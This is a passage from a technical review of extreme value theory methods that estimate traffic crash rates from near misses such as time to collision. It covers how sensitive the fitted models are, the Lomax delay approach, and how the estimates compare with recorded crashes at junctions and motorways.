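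The table gives the result for four shapes. Its last two columns show how many very close encounters each curve predicts in a week of recording, which would contain about 150 of the year's 8,000.

| Shape ξ | Chance of a crash per near miss | Crashes per year | TTC below 1 s, per week | TTC below 0.5 s, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e^(−5) = 0.00674 | 54 | 28 | 5.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.5^10 = 0.000977 | 7.8 | 24 | 2.6 |
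| −0.15 | 0.25^6.67 = 0.000097 | 0.8 | 22 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 0^5 = 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.6 |

With a shape of −0.2, the tail ends at −1.5 + 0.3/0.2 = 0, the crash boundary, so the estimated crash rate is zero. Changing the shape to 0 raises the estimate for the same junction to about one crash a week.

The four curves differ far less in the range an engineer can check, where they predict between 20 and 28 encounters a week below one second. A count of 24 has a chance error of about 4.5, so a week of video could easily be consistent with all four. The standard error of the shape ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of near misses beyond the threshold. For a shape of −0.1 and 150 near misses, this is 0.07, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.04. The shape in every row of the table lies inside this interval.

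Longer recording makes the estimate more precise. Songchitruksa and Tarko found by simulation that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts. In the example, a full year of near misses would narrow the interval for the shape to between −0.12 and −0.08, and the estimate to between about 5 and 12 crashes. That would rule out both a crash-free junction and one with a crash a week. But the calculation assumes that a single generalized Pareto curve holds from 1.5 seconds to contact. A good fit to the near misses can't confirm this, because few or none of them fall in the range covered by the extrapolation.

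Real data give reason to doubt that one curve describes the whole tail. In Brisbane, Arun and colleagues fitted a shape of −0.02 to modified TTC with a threshold of 0.5 seconds. Another of their models had a threshold of 0.74 seconds and a shape of −0.29. A single curve would give the same shape at both thresholds to within sampling error, but the gap is several times larger than that.

The estimated risk also depends on the choice of curve. In *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues analysed four hours of video from a crossing in Athens and fitted two kinds of curve to the 54 closest of 2,844 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. The generalized Pareto curve gave a risk of 0.021 and the other curve gave 0.006, while block maxima from the same video gave 0.069. The two curves scored almost equally on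 the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, at 141.9 for the generalized Pareto and 142.0 for the other, so an engineer who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to prefer either estimate. The generalized Pareto curve fitted better on a different test.

### Changing the scale of the measure

An engineer can also change the estimate by expressing the same measure differently. Orsini showed this in a driving simulator, where 60 young drivers each entered a roundabout 12 times among circulating cars that never braked for them. In 537 entries the driver was on a collision course with the car ahead, and five of these ended in a crash. Orsini set the five crashes aside and tried to predict their number from the other 532 entries.

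With negated TTC and a threshold of 0.73 seconds, the fitted scale was 0.53 and the shape was −0.74. The tail therefore ended at

−0.73 + 0.5315/0.7381 = −0.01,

a hundredth of a second before contact, and the predicted number of crashes was 0.00. A shape that low is also a warning sign. Orsini fitted the curves by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameters that make the data most probable, and that method is reliable only for shapes above −0.5.

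Orsini then replaced TTC with a shifted reciprocal, 1/(TTC + δ), where δ was 0.07 seconds. It rises as TTC falls and reaches 1/0.07 = 14.3 at contact. A TTC of 0.75 seconds becomes 1.2 and a TTC of 0.1 seconds becomes 5.9, so the last tenth of a second covers nearly two thirds of the distance from the threshold to a crash. This spreads out the closest encounters, and the fitted shape changed from −0.74 to +0.56. The fitted tail no longer had an upper limit, and the model predicted 7.45 crashes.

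That figure is too high for the curve Orsini fitted. The curve gives an encounter beyond the threshold a 0.0139 chance of being a crash, but Orsini multiplied this by all 537 entries, when only 93 were beyond the threshold. Multiplying by 93, as later chapters of the same dissertation do, gives 1.3 crashes. Orsini had also chosen the value of δ that gave the most predicted crashes, as a precaution. The transformation still matters because it changes the prediction from crashes being impossible to about one crash, but the estimate is further from the five actual crashes than the published comparison suggests.

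Extreme value theory doesn't determine which scale is right. An engineer who switches from TTC to BTN makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing, because BTN is proportional to 1/TTC for a stationary obstacle and a given speed. The best argument for a scale is probably the physical one that equal steps along it bring a crash closer by equal amounts.

Shifting the data before fitting can also change the predicted crash rate a great deal. For the motorway sections, Orsini subtracted the year's smallest TTC from every TTC before fitting, because Cavadas and colleagues had found that this improved some predictions. The year's closest encounter then has a value of zero, the same value as a crash. But a curve that fits the data well will put about one encounter a year at or beyond that value, however safe or dangerous the road is. Orsini's peaks-over-threshold predictions ranged from 0.06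 to 1.84 crashes a year, and may reflect this shift more than differences between the roads.

### Parameters that depend on traffic and site

The calculation so far assumes that every near miss at a site comes from the same distribution. This is implausible for a junction that is jammed at eight in the morning and empty at noon. Engineers can relax the assumption by making a parameter of the distribution depend on recorded conditions, called covariates.

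Cavadas and colleagues did this for overtaking on a simulated two-lane country road. Their 100 drivers completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres, and in 463 of them the TTC to the oncoming vehicle fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash. The researchers fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to those 463, treating each manoeuvre as a block. The location in their preferred model has the form

μ = constant + 0.026 × speed of the vehicle ahead − 0.023 × gap in the oncoming traffic + other terms,

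with speed in metres per second and the gap in seconds. The other terms cover road curvature, how closely the driver was following beforehand, and the driver's gender. The scale is 0.362 and the shape is −0.217 in all conditions.

If the vehicle ahead travels at 80 km/h instead of 60, μ rises by 0.14 seconds. Centred on the average location of −0.99, this rise nearly triples the chance of a head-on crash in a close overtaking manoeuvre, from about 0.9% to 2.5%. An engineer who averages conditions before calculating the risk can underestimate it. The chance at the average location is 1.6%, but the average of 0.9% and 2.5% is 1.7%, because raising μ increases the risk by more than lowering μ by the same amount reduces it.

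Like most such models, this one varies only the location and keeps the same shape for all conditions, even though the shape has the greatest effect on the extrapolation. Estimating a separate shape for each set of conditions would require far more near misses. The covariates also can't account for unrecorded factors, such as a distracted driver or a worn tyre. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) lists these unobserved differences among the problems that still need work.

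Another way to cope with too few near misses is to pool data from several sites. A Bayesian hierarchical model gives each site its own parameters but treats them as draws from a distribution shared by all the sites. This pulls each site's estimate towards the group's, and the pull is stronger for sites with less data. Arun and colleagues describe how Fu and Sayed applied such models to junctions with traffic lights. In those models, the location and scale parameters depended on conditions in each cycle of the lights, including traffic volume and how tightly the arriving cars were bunched.

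Suppose the junction in the earlier example had a fitted shape of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.1, while shapes at similar junctions averaged −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

(100 × −0.25 + 400 × −0.10) / 500 = −0.13.

If the shape is estimated from the junction's own data, with the scale still at 0.3, the predicted crash rate is zero. Using the pooled shape raises it to about 2.5 crashes a year, which is more sensible but relies mostly on data from other junctions.

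Pooling therefore works well only if the sites are similar. In Orsini's data, even two sections of the same three-lane motorway had shape parameters of −0.45 and −0.11, with standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.04, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A hierarchical model can allow for real differences between sites, but with only a few sites it can't estimate the size of those differences well.

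Bayesian methods can also understate uncertainty. For the Athens crossing, Kalantari and colleagues report a Bayesian estimate of 0.021 with an interval from 0.020 to 0.021. They had 54 near misses beyond the threshold. A count that size has a chance error of about 14% before anyone fits a curve, so the interval evidently leaves out much of the uncertainty.

### Combining two measures

TTC and PET can disagree about how dangerous a site is, which is a reason to use both. A two-measure model fits a curve to each and then estimates how far the two tend to be extreme together. The chance of a crash is the chance that at least one of them reaches its boundary:

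P(crash) = P(first reaches it) + P(second reaches it) − P(both reach it).

A common way to describe the dependence uses a single number r between 0 and 1. If G₁ and G₂ are the chances that each measure stays short of its boundary, the chance that both do is

exp{−[(−ln G₁)^(1/r) + (−ln G₂)^(1/r)]^r}.

The measures are independent at r = 1 and move together as r approaches 0. If each measure alone gives a 2% chance of a crash, the combined chance is just under 4% when they are independent and 2% when they always agree.

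Combining two near-miss measures makes most sense when they track different kinds of crash. A driver who overtakes can hit the oncoming car or clip the one just passed. Cavadas and colleagues therefore combined time to collision with the oncoming car and time headway to the passed car, and found that the two were only weakly related.

Orsini instead applied two measures to the same kind of crash. Drivers in a simulator made 230 left turns out of a side road, and five of them collided with a vehicle coming from the left. Using peaks over threshold, Orsini predicted 1.45 collisions from PET, 8.14 from TTC and 5.25 from the two together. The joint prediction is the closest to the actual five, but the fall from 8.14 to 5.25 must have come from the new thresholds and refitted curves in the joint model. Combining the measures can't lower the prediction by itself, because a crash on either measure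 counts, so the combined chance is never lower than the higher of the two. One of the refitted curves has a shape parameter of 1.73, which makes its tail so heavy that the average excess is infinite, and there is no reason to think this is realistic for cars at a junction.

An engineer can estimate severity by including Delta-V among the measures. Arun and colleagues did so for 12,471 rear-end conflicts in Brisbane, counting a crash as severe if its Delta-V would exceed about 16 m/s. The joint distribution gives the chance that an encounter both reaches the crash boundary and exceeds that Delta-V. Their best model, which combined required deceleration with Delta-V, estimated 0.40 severe and 5.80 non-severe crashes a year. State records showed 0.4 and 5.8, but the recorded severe rate was based on only two crashes in five years.

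Agreement this close is suspicious, and it counts for less because the researchers chose their thresholds partly by looking at the crash frequencies that resulted. Their scaling to a year is also hard to justify. In their model of modified TTC alone, the fitted curve gives a conflict beyond the threshold a 0.0162 chance of being a crash, and they multiply this chance by 365 to get 5.89 crashes a year. They don't use the number of conflicts beyond the threshold, which was 1,206. Including it would imply about 19 crashes during a few days of filming, at junctions that had about six a year.

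The study is more useful as a comparison between models. One of its other measures was the proportion of stopping distance, which is the gap divided by the distance the car needs for an emergency stop. This measure overlapped heavily with TTC and required deceleration, and adding it made the estimates less precise. With all four measures, the interval for non-severe crashes ran from 0.4 to 36.6 a year, compared with 1.5 to 11.8 with only required deceleration and Delta-V.

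### Crashes as responses that come too late

The methods above treat crashes as the far end of a continuous scale of encounters. Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts and the Lomax*, starts instead from the cause of the encounter. The encounter begins with a failure, such as a driver looking away and not noticing that the car in front has slowed. The gap shrinks below what the driver would normally accept, and from that moment the driver's response is late. The result is a conflict if the driver still responds in time, and a crash if the delay uses up all the time that was left.

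The quantity to model is then the delay, x. If the shortest acceptable TTC is 1.5 seconds and the driver's evasive action stops it falling at 1.1, the delay was 0.4 seconds. Tarko argues that when drivers are unaware of the hazard to begin with, these delays follow a Lomax distribution:

F(x) = 1 − (1 + θx)^(−k).

One way to derive this formula is to assume that each driver has a constant chance per second of noticing the danger, and that this chance varies from case to case. Most drivers notice quickly, and the long delays come mainly from the few who were very unlikely to look up in any given second.

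A crash happens when the delay exceeds the acceptable TTC, written x_c. Among n failures, the expected number of crashes is therefore

n × (1 + θx_c)^(−k).

Data from conflicts are usually too sparse to estimate both θ and k. In a conference presentation, Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-crash Relationship*, recommends setting θ = 1/x_c, which reduces the formula to n × 2^(−k). If c of the n failures ended in a crash and the others had delays x₁, x₂ and so on, the maximum likelihood estimate is

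k = (n − c) / [Σ ln(1 + xᵢ/x_c) + c × ln 2].

Tarko applied this to rear-end conflicts from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Men aged 16 to 24 had 52 conflicts and a k of about 7.0, which gives 52 × 2^(−7.0), or about 0.4 expected crashes. Women aged 45 to 64 had 47 conflicts, counted with a slightly different threshold, and a k of about 11, which gives about 0.02 expected crashes. The young men had about 20 times as many expected crashes because they tended to respond later. A fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts would have given the two groups similar estimates.

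The Lomax is a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of 1/k. Its shape is therefore always positive, so the tail never ends and the predicted number of crashes can never be zero. Near-miss data usually leave open whether the tail ends, but Tarko's theory of delay implies that it does not. In the earlier example, an exponential tail with an average excess of 0.3 seconds gave 54 crashes a year. A Lomax distribution with the same average and θ = 1/1.5 has a k of 6 and gives 8,000 × 2^(−6) = 125 crashes a year. If the theory is right, engineers underestimate the danger when they fit negative shapes, as they often do.

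The method depends on recognising failures. A driver who follows closely on purpose, fully alert, hasn't failed in Tarko's sense and doesn't belong in the data. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems*, a dissertation supervised by Tarko, proposes looking for signs of a sudden response in the vehicle's acceleration. It measures TTC from the end of the evasive action to the collision that would have followed. Selecting SHRP2 conflicts this way gave an expected number of crashes similar to the number in the study.

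Fixing θ in advance makes the estimate somewhat less accurate. In Tarko's simulations, changing θ across a plausible range moved the maximum likelihood estimate from 0.30 to 0.71 crashes, though *Maximum likelihood method of estimating the conflict-crash relationship* describes the error from a wrong θ as limited. Chance had a larger effect. With 100 conflicts, 90% of the estimates fell between about 0.15 and 1.0, a wider spread than the gap between the safest and riskiest groups of drivers. A hundred conflicts are therefore too few to rank drivers reliably, even if the delays follow a Lomax distribution.

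Sha, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety impact of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, used Tarko's method for automated vehicles because they had no suitable crash data. They simulated traffic in part of Manchester and raised the automated share of cars from zero to 80%. Conflicts fell by 53% to 58%, depending on the lane layout, and estimated crashes by 34% to 48%. Part of the fall in conflicts comes from how they were defined, because an encounter counted as a conflict below 1.5 seconds for a human driver but only below 0.5 seconds for a more advanced automated car. Applying the Lomax distribution to these cars is also questionable, because Tarko derived it for people who are slow to notice a hazard.

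## How the estimates compare with recorded crashes

Engineers can check an estimate of crashes per year against the crashes that police recorded at the same place. Most users of extreme value theory have no such check. Songchitruksa and Tarko point out that someone who extrapolates from daily sea levels to a rare flood may be predicting an event that has never happened. A busy junction, however, can have several crashes in a few years. Comparing estimates with recorded crashes in ordinary traffic therefore gives the most direct evidence on whether the method works, and the results are mixed.

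### Eight hours of video against four years of crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko filmed junctions with traffic lights in Indiana for eight hours each. They measured the PET between vehicles driving straight through from different roads, and fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the shortest PETs in each 15-minute period. They scaled the result up to four years of daylight (17,651 hours) and compared it with the right-angle crashes that police recorded in daylight from 1997 to 2000.

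| Junction | Recorded crashes in 4 years | Estimated crashes in 4 years | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 |
| B | 7 | 387 | 3.9 to 1,981 |
| C | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| E | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |
| G | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| H | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| I | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.002 |
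| L | 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 |

Without junction B, the estimates add up to 53 crashes, and the police recorded 51. As in Kansas City, the totals are close because large errors at individual junctions cancel out. The estimate for A is twice the recorded number, while six junctions have an estimate of zero, although five of them had crashes, 16 in all. The typical (root-mean-square) error over the 11 junctions is 6.0 crashes. Using the group's recorded average of 4.6 for every junction would reduce the typical error to 4.8, but would require crash records, which the video estimates don't need.

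At junction B, queues backed up across the junction in busy periods, and cars crept across one another's paths with very short PETs. A PET of one second in a slow queue is much less dangerous than one caused by a driver running a red light, but both have the same effect on the fitted curve. The researchers had already removed the slowest fifth of the crossings there. Without that step, and with a simpler model, the estimate was 842.

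Junction D had the opposite problem, with seven recorded crashes but an estimate of zero. It rained there from 4 to 6 p.m. on the day of filming, and PETs grew longer just as the rush hour began. The researchers suspect that drivers were more careful because of the rain. If so, that one wet afternoon may explain the low estimate.

Songchitruksa and Tarko simulated junctions A and E to find out how much video would be enough. They fitted a curve to the PETs at each junction, constrained it to produce roughly the recorded number of crashes, drew artificial days of traffic from it, and applied their method to those days. With 30 to 50 eight-hour days, the estimates were about as precise as four years of crash counts. Songchitruksa, in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, describes the requirement as "a few weeks", although 50 working days is ten weeks.

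More video doesn't help if the blocks are too short. At junction E, 15-minute blocks contained only about six PETs each, and the simulated estimates stayed too low even with hundreds of days of data. Half-hour blocks, with about 12 PETs each, removed the bias. Short blocks may explain most of the zeros in the table, because the five junctions with fewer short PETs than E all have an estimate of zero.

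The simulation also doesn't test whether the extrapolation is right, because the artificial traffic came from a single curve that continued smoothly to a crash. The method's main assumption was therefore true by construction.

### Ranking junctions

A method may rank junctions well and still get every crash rate wrong, so whether the Indiana results are a success depends on how an engineer needs to use them. A highway department with money to rebuild two junctions only has to know which two are the most dangerous, but a maker of automated vehicles needs the crash rate itself to compare it with the rate for human drivers.

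Without junction B, the correlation between the estimates and the recorded crashes is 0.93, which Songchitruksa and Tarko call "very promising". It is 0.22 with B included and 0.64 with both A and B left out. A correlation that depends this much on one or two junctions is weak evidence that the method can rank the others. The method also can't rank the six junctions with an estimate of zero against each other, although their recorded crashes range from none to seven.

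The researchers also ranked junctions by return level, which is the value that the fitted curve should reach once in a given period, such as the closest encounter expected in four years. The return level changes less than the crash estimate when the fitted tail changes, and it can distinguish two junctions that both have an estimated crash rate of zero. Across all 12 junctions, including B, the four-year return level had a correlation of 0.63 with the recorded crashes. It still placed B very close to A, which had more than twice as many crashes.

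Zheng, Ismail and Meng (2014) also favoured return levels in *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches*. They measured PET in 4,189 lane changes on 29 stretches of Chinese freeway, using about three hours of video for each stretch, and compared the results with past crashes on the same stretches. Peaks over threshold did better than block maxima in these short recordings, but the crash estimates varied so much that the researchers recommended using return levels to assess safety. That is sensible for a highway department but less useful for judging an automated vehicle, because a return level can't be converted into a number of crashes.

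### Falling inside a wide interval

In Indiana, the recorded number of crashes fell inside the 95% interval at nine of the 12 junctions. This is an easy test to pass when an interval is as wide as junction A's, which runs from 0 to 850. The recorded number fell outside the interval at junctions D, H and K, where the intervals were among the narrowest, with both ends close to zero.

Songchitruksa and Tarko attribute the wide intervals to the short recordings. They also tried a stricter test, which an estimate passes if it falls inside the interval around the recorded number of crashes. For example, seven crashes in four years are consistent with a true rate of between 2.8 and 14.4 crashes per four years. They report that seven of the 12 estimates passed, but their published figures support only five, because an estimate of zero can't be right for a junction where a crash has happened.

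Orsini had far more data, with a year of radar recordings from each of the 19 Italian motorway sections. The motorway operator supplied records of 1,575 rear-end crashes on the two motorways from 2011 to 2016. At about 90% of the sections, the average yearly number of rear-end crashes fell within the prediction's 95% interval.

These intervals are narrower than those in Indiana but still wide for such small numbers. Peaks over threshold predicted 0.68 crashes a year for one section, with an interval from 0 to 2.67, and 1.60 for another, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.21. A rate of 0.5 crashes a year lies inside 18 of the 19 intervals, so the method would have scored 95% if every section had exactly that rate, even though its predictions ranged from 0.06 to 1.84. A score of 90% is therefore not evidence that the method distinguishes safe sections from dangerous ones.

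*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) used simulated traffic instead of video. The study modelled five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, simulating the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. five times at each junction and measuring two-dimensional TTC. One set of simulated drivers followed fixed rules. Another was controlled by a machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Police recorded 17 crashes between vehicles at the five junctions from 2021 to 2023.

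The estimates from the rule-based drivers' near misses were either zero or invalid, because the fitted shape parameter was below −1. For the learned drivers, the researchers fitted a curve to each simulated hour separately and averaged the five estimates. These averages fell inside the interval around the recorded crashes at all five junctions.

A perfect score was easy to get here too, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years, which makes the intervals wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year for every junction would also have been inside all five intervals. Its average error would be 0.65 crashes a year, barely worse than the 0.61 for the learned drivers.

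Liu and colleagues defend using only five junctions by saying that they wanted to compare two kinds of simulation, not to build a crash model for use elsewhere. Five is enough to show that the rule-based drivers, with their default settings, were useless for estimating crashes. Earlier researchers got usable results from the same type of rules, but only after adjusting them to recorded traffic at each junction, which is impossible for a junction that hasn't been built.

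### Predicting the rate

The Leeds results also show how unstable the estimated rate can be. When the researchers pooled the near misses from all five simulated hours and fitted one curve, the estimate for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, compared with 1 in the police record. The estimate for another fell from 4.25 to 2.11, compared with a recorded 2.67. Only three of the five pooled estimates were inside the interval around the recorded crashes, but their average error was slightly smaller, at 0.56.

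Averaging separate fits tends to give higher estimates because a single fit with a heavy tail can greatly raise the average. For example, an average of 1.79 could come from four estimates near zero and one near nine. Pooling gives the curve more data, which should normally make it more reliable, so the higher score for the separate fits may be partly luck.

Liu and colleagues scaled the morning peak up to all 8,760 hours of the year, which assumes that the roads are as busy at 3 a.m. as in the morning peak. Like Arun and colleagues' calculation for Brisbane, their published formula also leaves out the number of near misses per hour. If they followed the formula as printed, the match with the police record is hard to interpret.

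The researchers also counted the crashes the learned drivers had in simulation. Three junctions had none. In five hours, one junction had a single crash, which scales to 1,752 a year, and another had 27, or 47,304 a year. The learned drivers' near misses looked realistic, but they crashed far too often or not at all, probably because their training data contained hardly any crashes. Extrapolating from their near misses gave much better estimates than counting their crashes.

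Borsos and colleagues compared methods at one junction in Minsk, using the two days of video described earlier. Crash records for the 11 years before filming listed five crashes between a vehicle turning left and one going straight, or about one every 800 days. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Method | Near misses included | Number in two days | Estimated days per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
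| Block maxima | TTC below 3.5 s | 31 | 0.9 |
| Block maxima | TTC below 5 s | 100 | 4.9 |
| Block maxima | T2 below 2 s | 130 | 1.6 |
| Block maxima | T2 below 3.5 s | 443 | 2.7 |
| Peaks over threshold | TTC below 4 s | 48 | 245 |
| Peaks over threshold | T2 below 2 s | 130 | 28 |

The same 130 near misses give an estimate of one crash every 1.6 days with one method and one every 28 days with the other. The estimate closest to the record, one crash every 245 days, comes from only 48 near misses. Its fitted shape parameter is −0.20, with a standard error of 0.12. With the scale parameter unchanged, raising the shape by one standard error would change the estimate to one crash every six days, and lowering it by one standard error would change the estimate to no crashes at all.

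Driving simulators offer a cleaner comparison, because the computer records every crash. Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, analysed the same overtaking experiment as Cavadas and colleagues, which had produced 463 near misses and nine head-on crashes. They left the crashes out when fitting their block maxima model, which gave each close overtaking manoeuvre a 0.0179 chance of ending in a crash. The actual proportion was 9 in 472, or 0.0191.

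This is probably the closest match between an estimated rate and recorded crashes in any of these studies. But the published interval, from 0.0177 to 0.0182, is far too narrow. Its width is about what sampling error alone would give for the million manoeuvres simulated. The real uncertainty comes from the fitted curve, where moving the shape parameter by one standard error, with the other parameters unchanged, gives estimates from 0.009 to 0.029. There were also only nine recorded crashes, which by themselves are consistent with a chance between 0.009 and 0.036.

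### Unreported crashes

Police records are an imperfect standard because people don't report every crash, and drivers are least likely to report a minor bump. An estimate from a fitted curve includes any contact between vehicles, however slight, so even a perfect estimate should be higher than the police count.

Under-reporting matters a great deal in Minsk, where all 32 recorded crashes of all types at the junction caused only property damage. Borsos and colleagues cite it as a reason to trust the estimate of one crash every 245 days. That estimate would be correct if about two thirds of left-turn crashes went unrecorded, which is plausible for minor damage. For the estimate of one every 28 days to be correct, 97% would have to be missing from the records. For even the lowest crash rate estimated from block maxima, one every 4.9 days, the figure is more than 99%.

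Nobody knows what share of crashes at this junction went unreported, so an analyst can use under-reporting to excuse almost any estimate that is moderately too high. If an estimate is already too low, any unreported crashes would put it even further from the true number. This applies to the junctions in Indiana that had several recorded crashes but an estimate of zero.

Under-reporting distorts a ranking of junctions less than it distorts their crash rates. If drivers report half the crashes at every junction, the recorded rates are halved but the order stays the same. The order can still be wrong if one junction has mostly low-speed collisions, which often go unreported, and another has mostly serious crashes that always reach the police.

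Crash records also cover different conditions from the video. Songchitruksa and Tarko warn that the junction and its surroundings must not have changed between the years of the crash record and the day of filming. They add that this is a limitation of the test and doesn't count against extreme value theory. That is fair, but it also means a bad result can always be blamed on the test. Borsos and colleagues describe a similar argument from researchers who filmed 16 motorway merging areas for 56 to 88 minutes each and compared the results with five years of crashes. Those researchers conceded that such short recordings could hardly represent five years, but argued that the comparison still gave "some reference for model evaluation".

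### Choosing a model after seeing the crashes

An analyst has to choose a measure, a threshold, a type of curve and a way to scale up the result. An analyst who already knows the crash counts can try several combinations and keep the one whose estimate is closest to them. A close match is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work at a junction with no crash record, where engineers most need it.

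Suppose ten models give estimates spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between a tenth of the true rate and ten times it. Each has an 18% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. If their errors are independent, there is an 86% chance that at least one comes that close. Real models share data and assumptions, so the real chance would be lower, but a close match from the best of ten models is still much weaker evidence of accuracy than one from the only model tried.

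Farah and Azevedo used the crash record in this way when they applied peaks over threshold to the overtaking data. Thresholds of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 seconds gave estimated crash probabilities of 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0024 and 0.0063. The last estimate was closest to the recorded proportion of 0.0070 (9 crashes in 1,287 manoeuvres). They took this as a sign that 0.25 seconds was the suitable threshold, though they acknowledged that the curve fitted less well at that threshold.

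Matching 0.0063 to 0.0070 is also a mistake, because the first is the chance of a crash once TTC has fallen below 0.25 seconds, while the second is the proportion of all overtaking manoeuvres that ended in a crash. The paper gives the number of near misses for the 0.5-second threshold. The correct calculation there multiplies the 113 near misses by the 0.0024 chance of a crash, which predicts about 0.3 crashes, but nine occurred. Orsini made the same mistake with the roundabout experiment.

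In the motorway study, Orsini had to decide how long a stretch of road each radar represented. A radar measures TTC at one point, but crashes happen along a road, and a longer stretch has more of them. Orsini compared the predictions with the crashes on stretches of six lengths, from 100 metres to 5 kilometres, to find the best match. Choosing the length this way is much like multiplying every prediction by whatever constant fits best. Orsini replies that the aim was only to find the right order of magnitude for the length. But if the length is wrong by a factor of ten, the crash rate per kilometre is wrong by roughly a factor of ten too, so the study can't confirm the predicted rate.

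Songchitruksa and Tarko emphasise that they fitted their curves without using crash counts, which is the method's main attraction. They also chose between models by how well each fitted the PETs. However, their first models estimated zero crashes at 12 of 16 junctions, which they treated as a problem to solve. They removed some PETs from slow queues, let the curve depend on traffic, and dropped four junctions with very few near misses. Each step has a reasonable justification, but an analyst who knows that zero is wrong has a reason to keep changing the model until fewer zeros appear.

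Comparing many models on a few sites has the same weakness. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) used data from four junctions with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia. It tested block maxima, a variant of it that keeps several values from each block, and peaks over threshold with either a fixed or a changing threshold, applying them to modified TTC and PET separately and together. A changing threshold gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one. The better method with a single measure depended on the measure, but when both were used together, peaks over threshold with a changing threshold was more accurate overall than the corresponding block maxima model.

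There were more models than junctions, so the ranking of the models could easily change at four other junctions. Results from elsewhere disagree about which method is better. Peaks over threshold did better on the Chinese freeways and in Minsk, while Farah and Azevedo found block maxima more stable in their simulator. They suggest that block maxima need more data, which may explain part of the difference. An engineer studying a new junction would have to choose a method without knowing which of these places the junction most resembles.

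### Was any forecast fixed in advance?

None of these researchers reports making a forecast before the crashes happened. In Indiana, Italy, Minsk and Leeds, the crashes were already on record when the researchers calculated their estimates. Liu and colleagues did hypothesise at the start of their work that near misses from learned drivers would predict crashes better than those from rule-based drivers, and that the learned drivers' own crashes would predict badly. Both hypotheses were correct, but neither was numerical.

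Farah and Azevedo came closest to an advance forecast when they tested their fitted models on a second experiment. Another 100 people drove in the simulator under the same instructions and completed 562 overtaking manoeuvres, nine of which ended in a head-on crash. The researchers applied the curves from the first experiment without refitting them, so the new crashes could not influence the fit. The crashes were already public, though, because Farah and Toledo had described the second experiment in an earlier paper.

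| Model from the first experiment | Predicted crashes | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Block maxima, same curve for all conditions | 3.0 | 9 |
| Block maxima, curve varies with conditions | 3.4 | 9 |
| Peaks over threshold, same curve for all conditions | 1.4 | 9 |
| Peaks over threshold, curve varies with conditions | 16.3 | 9 |

The block maxima model, which had matched the first experiment almost perfectly, predicted 3.0 crashes in this one, a third of the nine recorded. If that prediction were right, nine or more crashes would happen in about one in 280 experiments. The 1.4 in the table is higher than the fitted curve implies, because the researchers again multiplied by all 562 manoeuvres instead of only those with a TTC below the model's threshold of 0.5 seconds. Only 166 had a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and fewer still were below 0.5, so the correct prediction is at most 0.4. The 16.3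 is probably too high for the same reason.

Farah and Azevedo attribute the poor predictions to a change between the two experiments. The first used a few fixed vehicle speeds, while in the second the computer drew speeds at random from a range, which led to shorter TTCs. They also point out that the last model, though unstable, did indicate that the second experiment was more dangerous. The explanation is reasonable, but the change is mild compared with the difference between two real junctions, or between four dry weekdays and a whole year. Models that let the curve vary with conditions should handle it, yet one of them still predicted less than half the crashes.

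A proper advance test in real traffic would be simple. Researchers could publish their estimates for a group of junctions, along with the thresholds and intervals, and then compare them with the crashes that follow. The 12 junctions in Indiana had 58 crashes in four years, while the estimates for them, including junction B, add up to 440. A count of 58 is large enough to show that even a forecast of 40 or 80 was wrong.

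## Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

All of these estimates assume that, once an encounter has passed the threshold, a single distribution describes how close it comes to a crash, up to and beyond the crash boundary. Crashes then lie at the far end of the same distribution as near misses and differ from them only in degree. Davis and colleagues recount that Campbell and others included this condition in their original 1996 proposal, warning that extreme value methods may fail if crashes and normal driving come from different populations.

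Many crashes plausibly have the same causes as near misses. Suppose a driver glances at the radio just as the car ahead brakes. The driver narrowly avoids a crash by looking up after one second, but crashes if the glance lasts a second and a half. The cause is the same in both cases, and glances vary continuously in length, so the number of short glances is evidence of how often long ones occur.

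The main objection is that in a near miss somebody usually reacted in time, while many crashes happen because nobody reacted. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all, so they will rarely have a near miss unless the other road user gets out of the way.

### A mixture of attentive and inattentive drivers

Suppose a junction has 10,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. In 9,990 of them the driver is attentive, and the amount by which the lowest TTC falls below 1.5 seconds follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.15 seconds. The chance that such an encounter ends in a crash, with TTC falling the full 1.5 seconds to zero, is e^(−1.5/0.15) = e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. In the other 10 encounters the driver never looks up. Half of these end in a crash. In the rest, the other road user avoids the collision, and the lowest TTCs are spread evenly between 0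 and 1.5 seconds.

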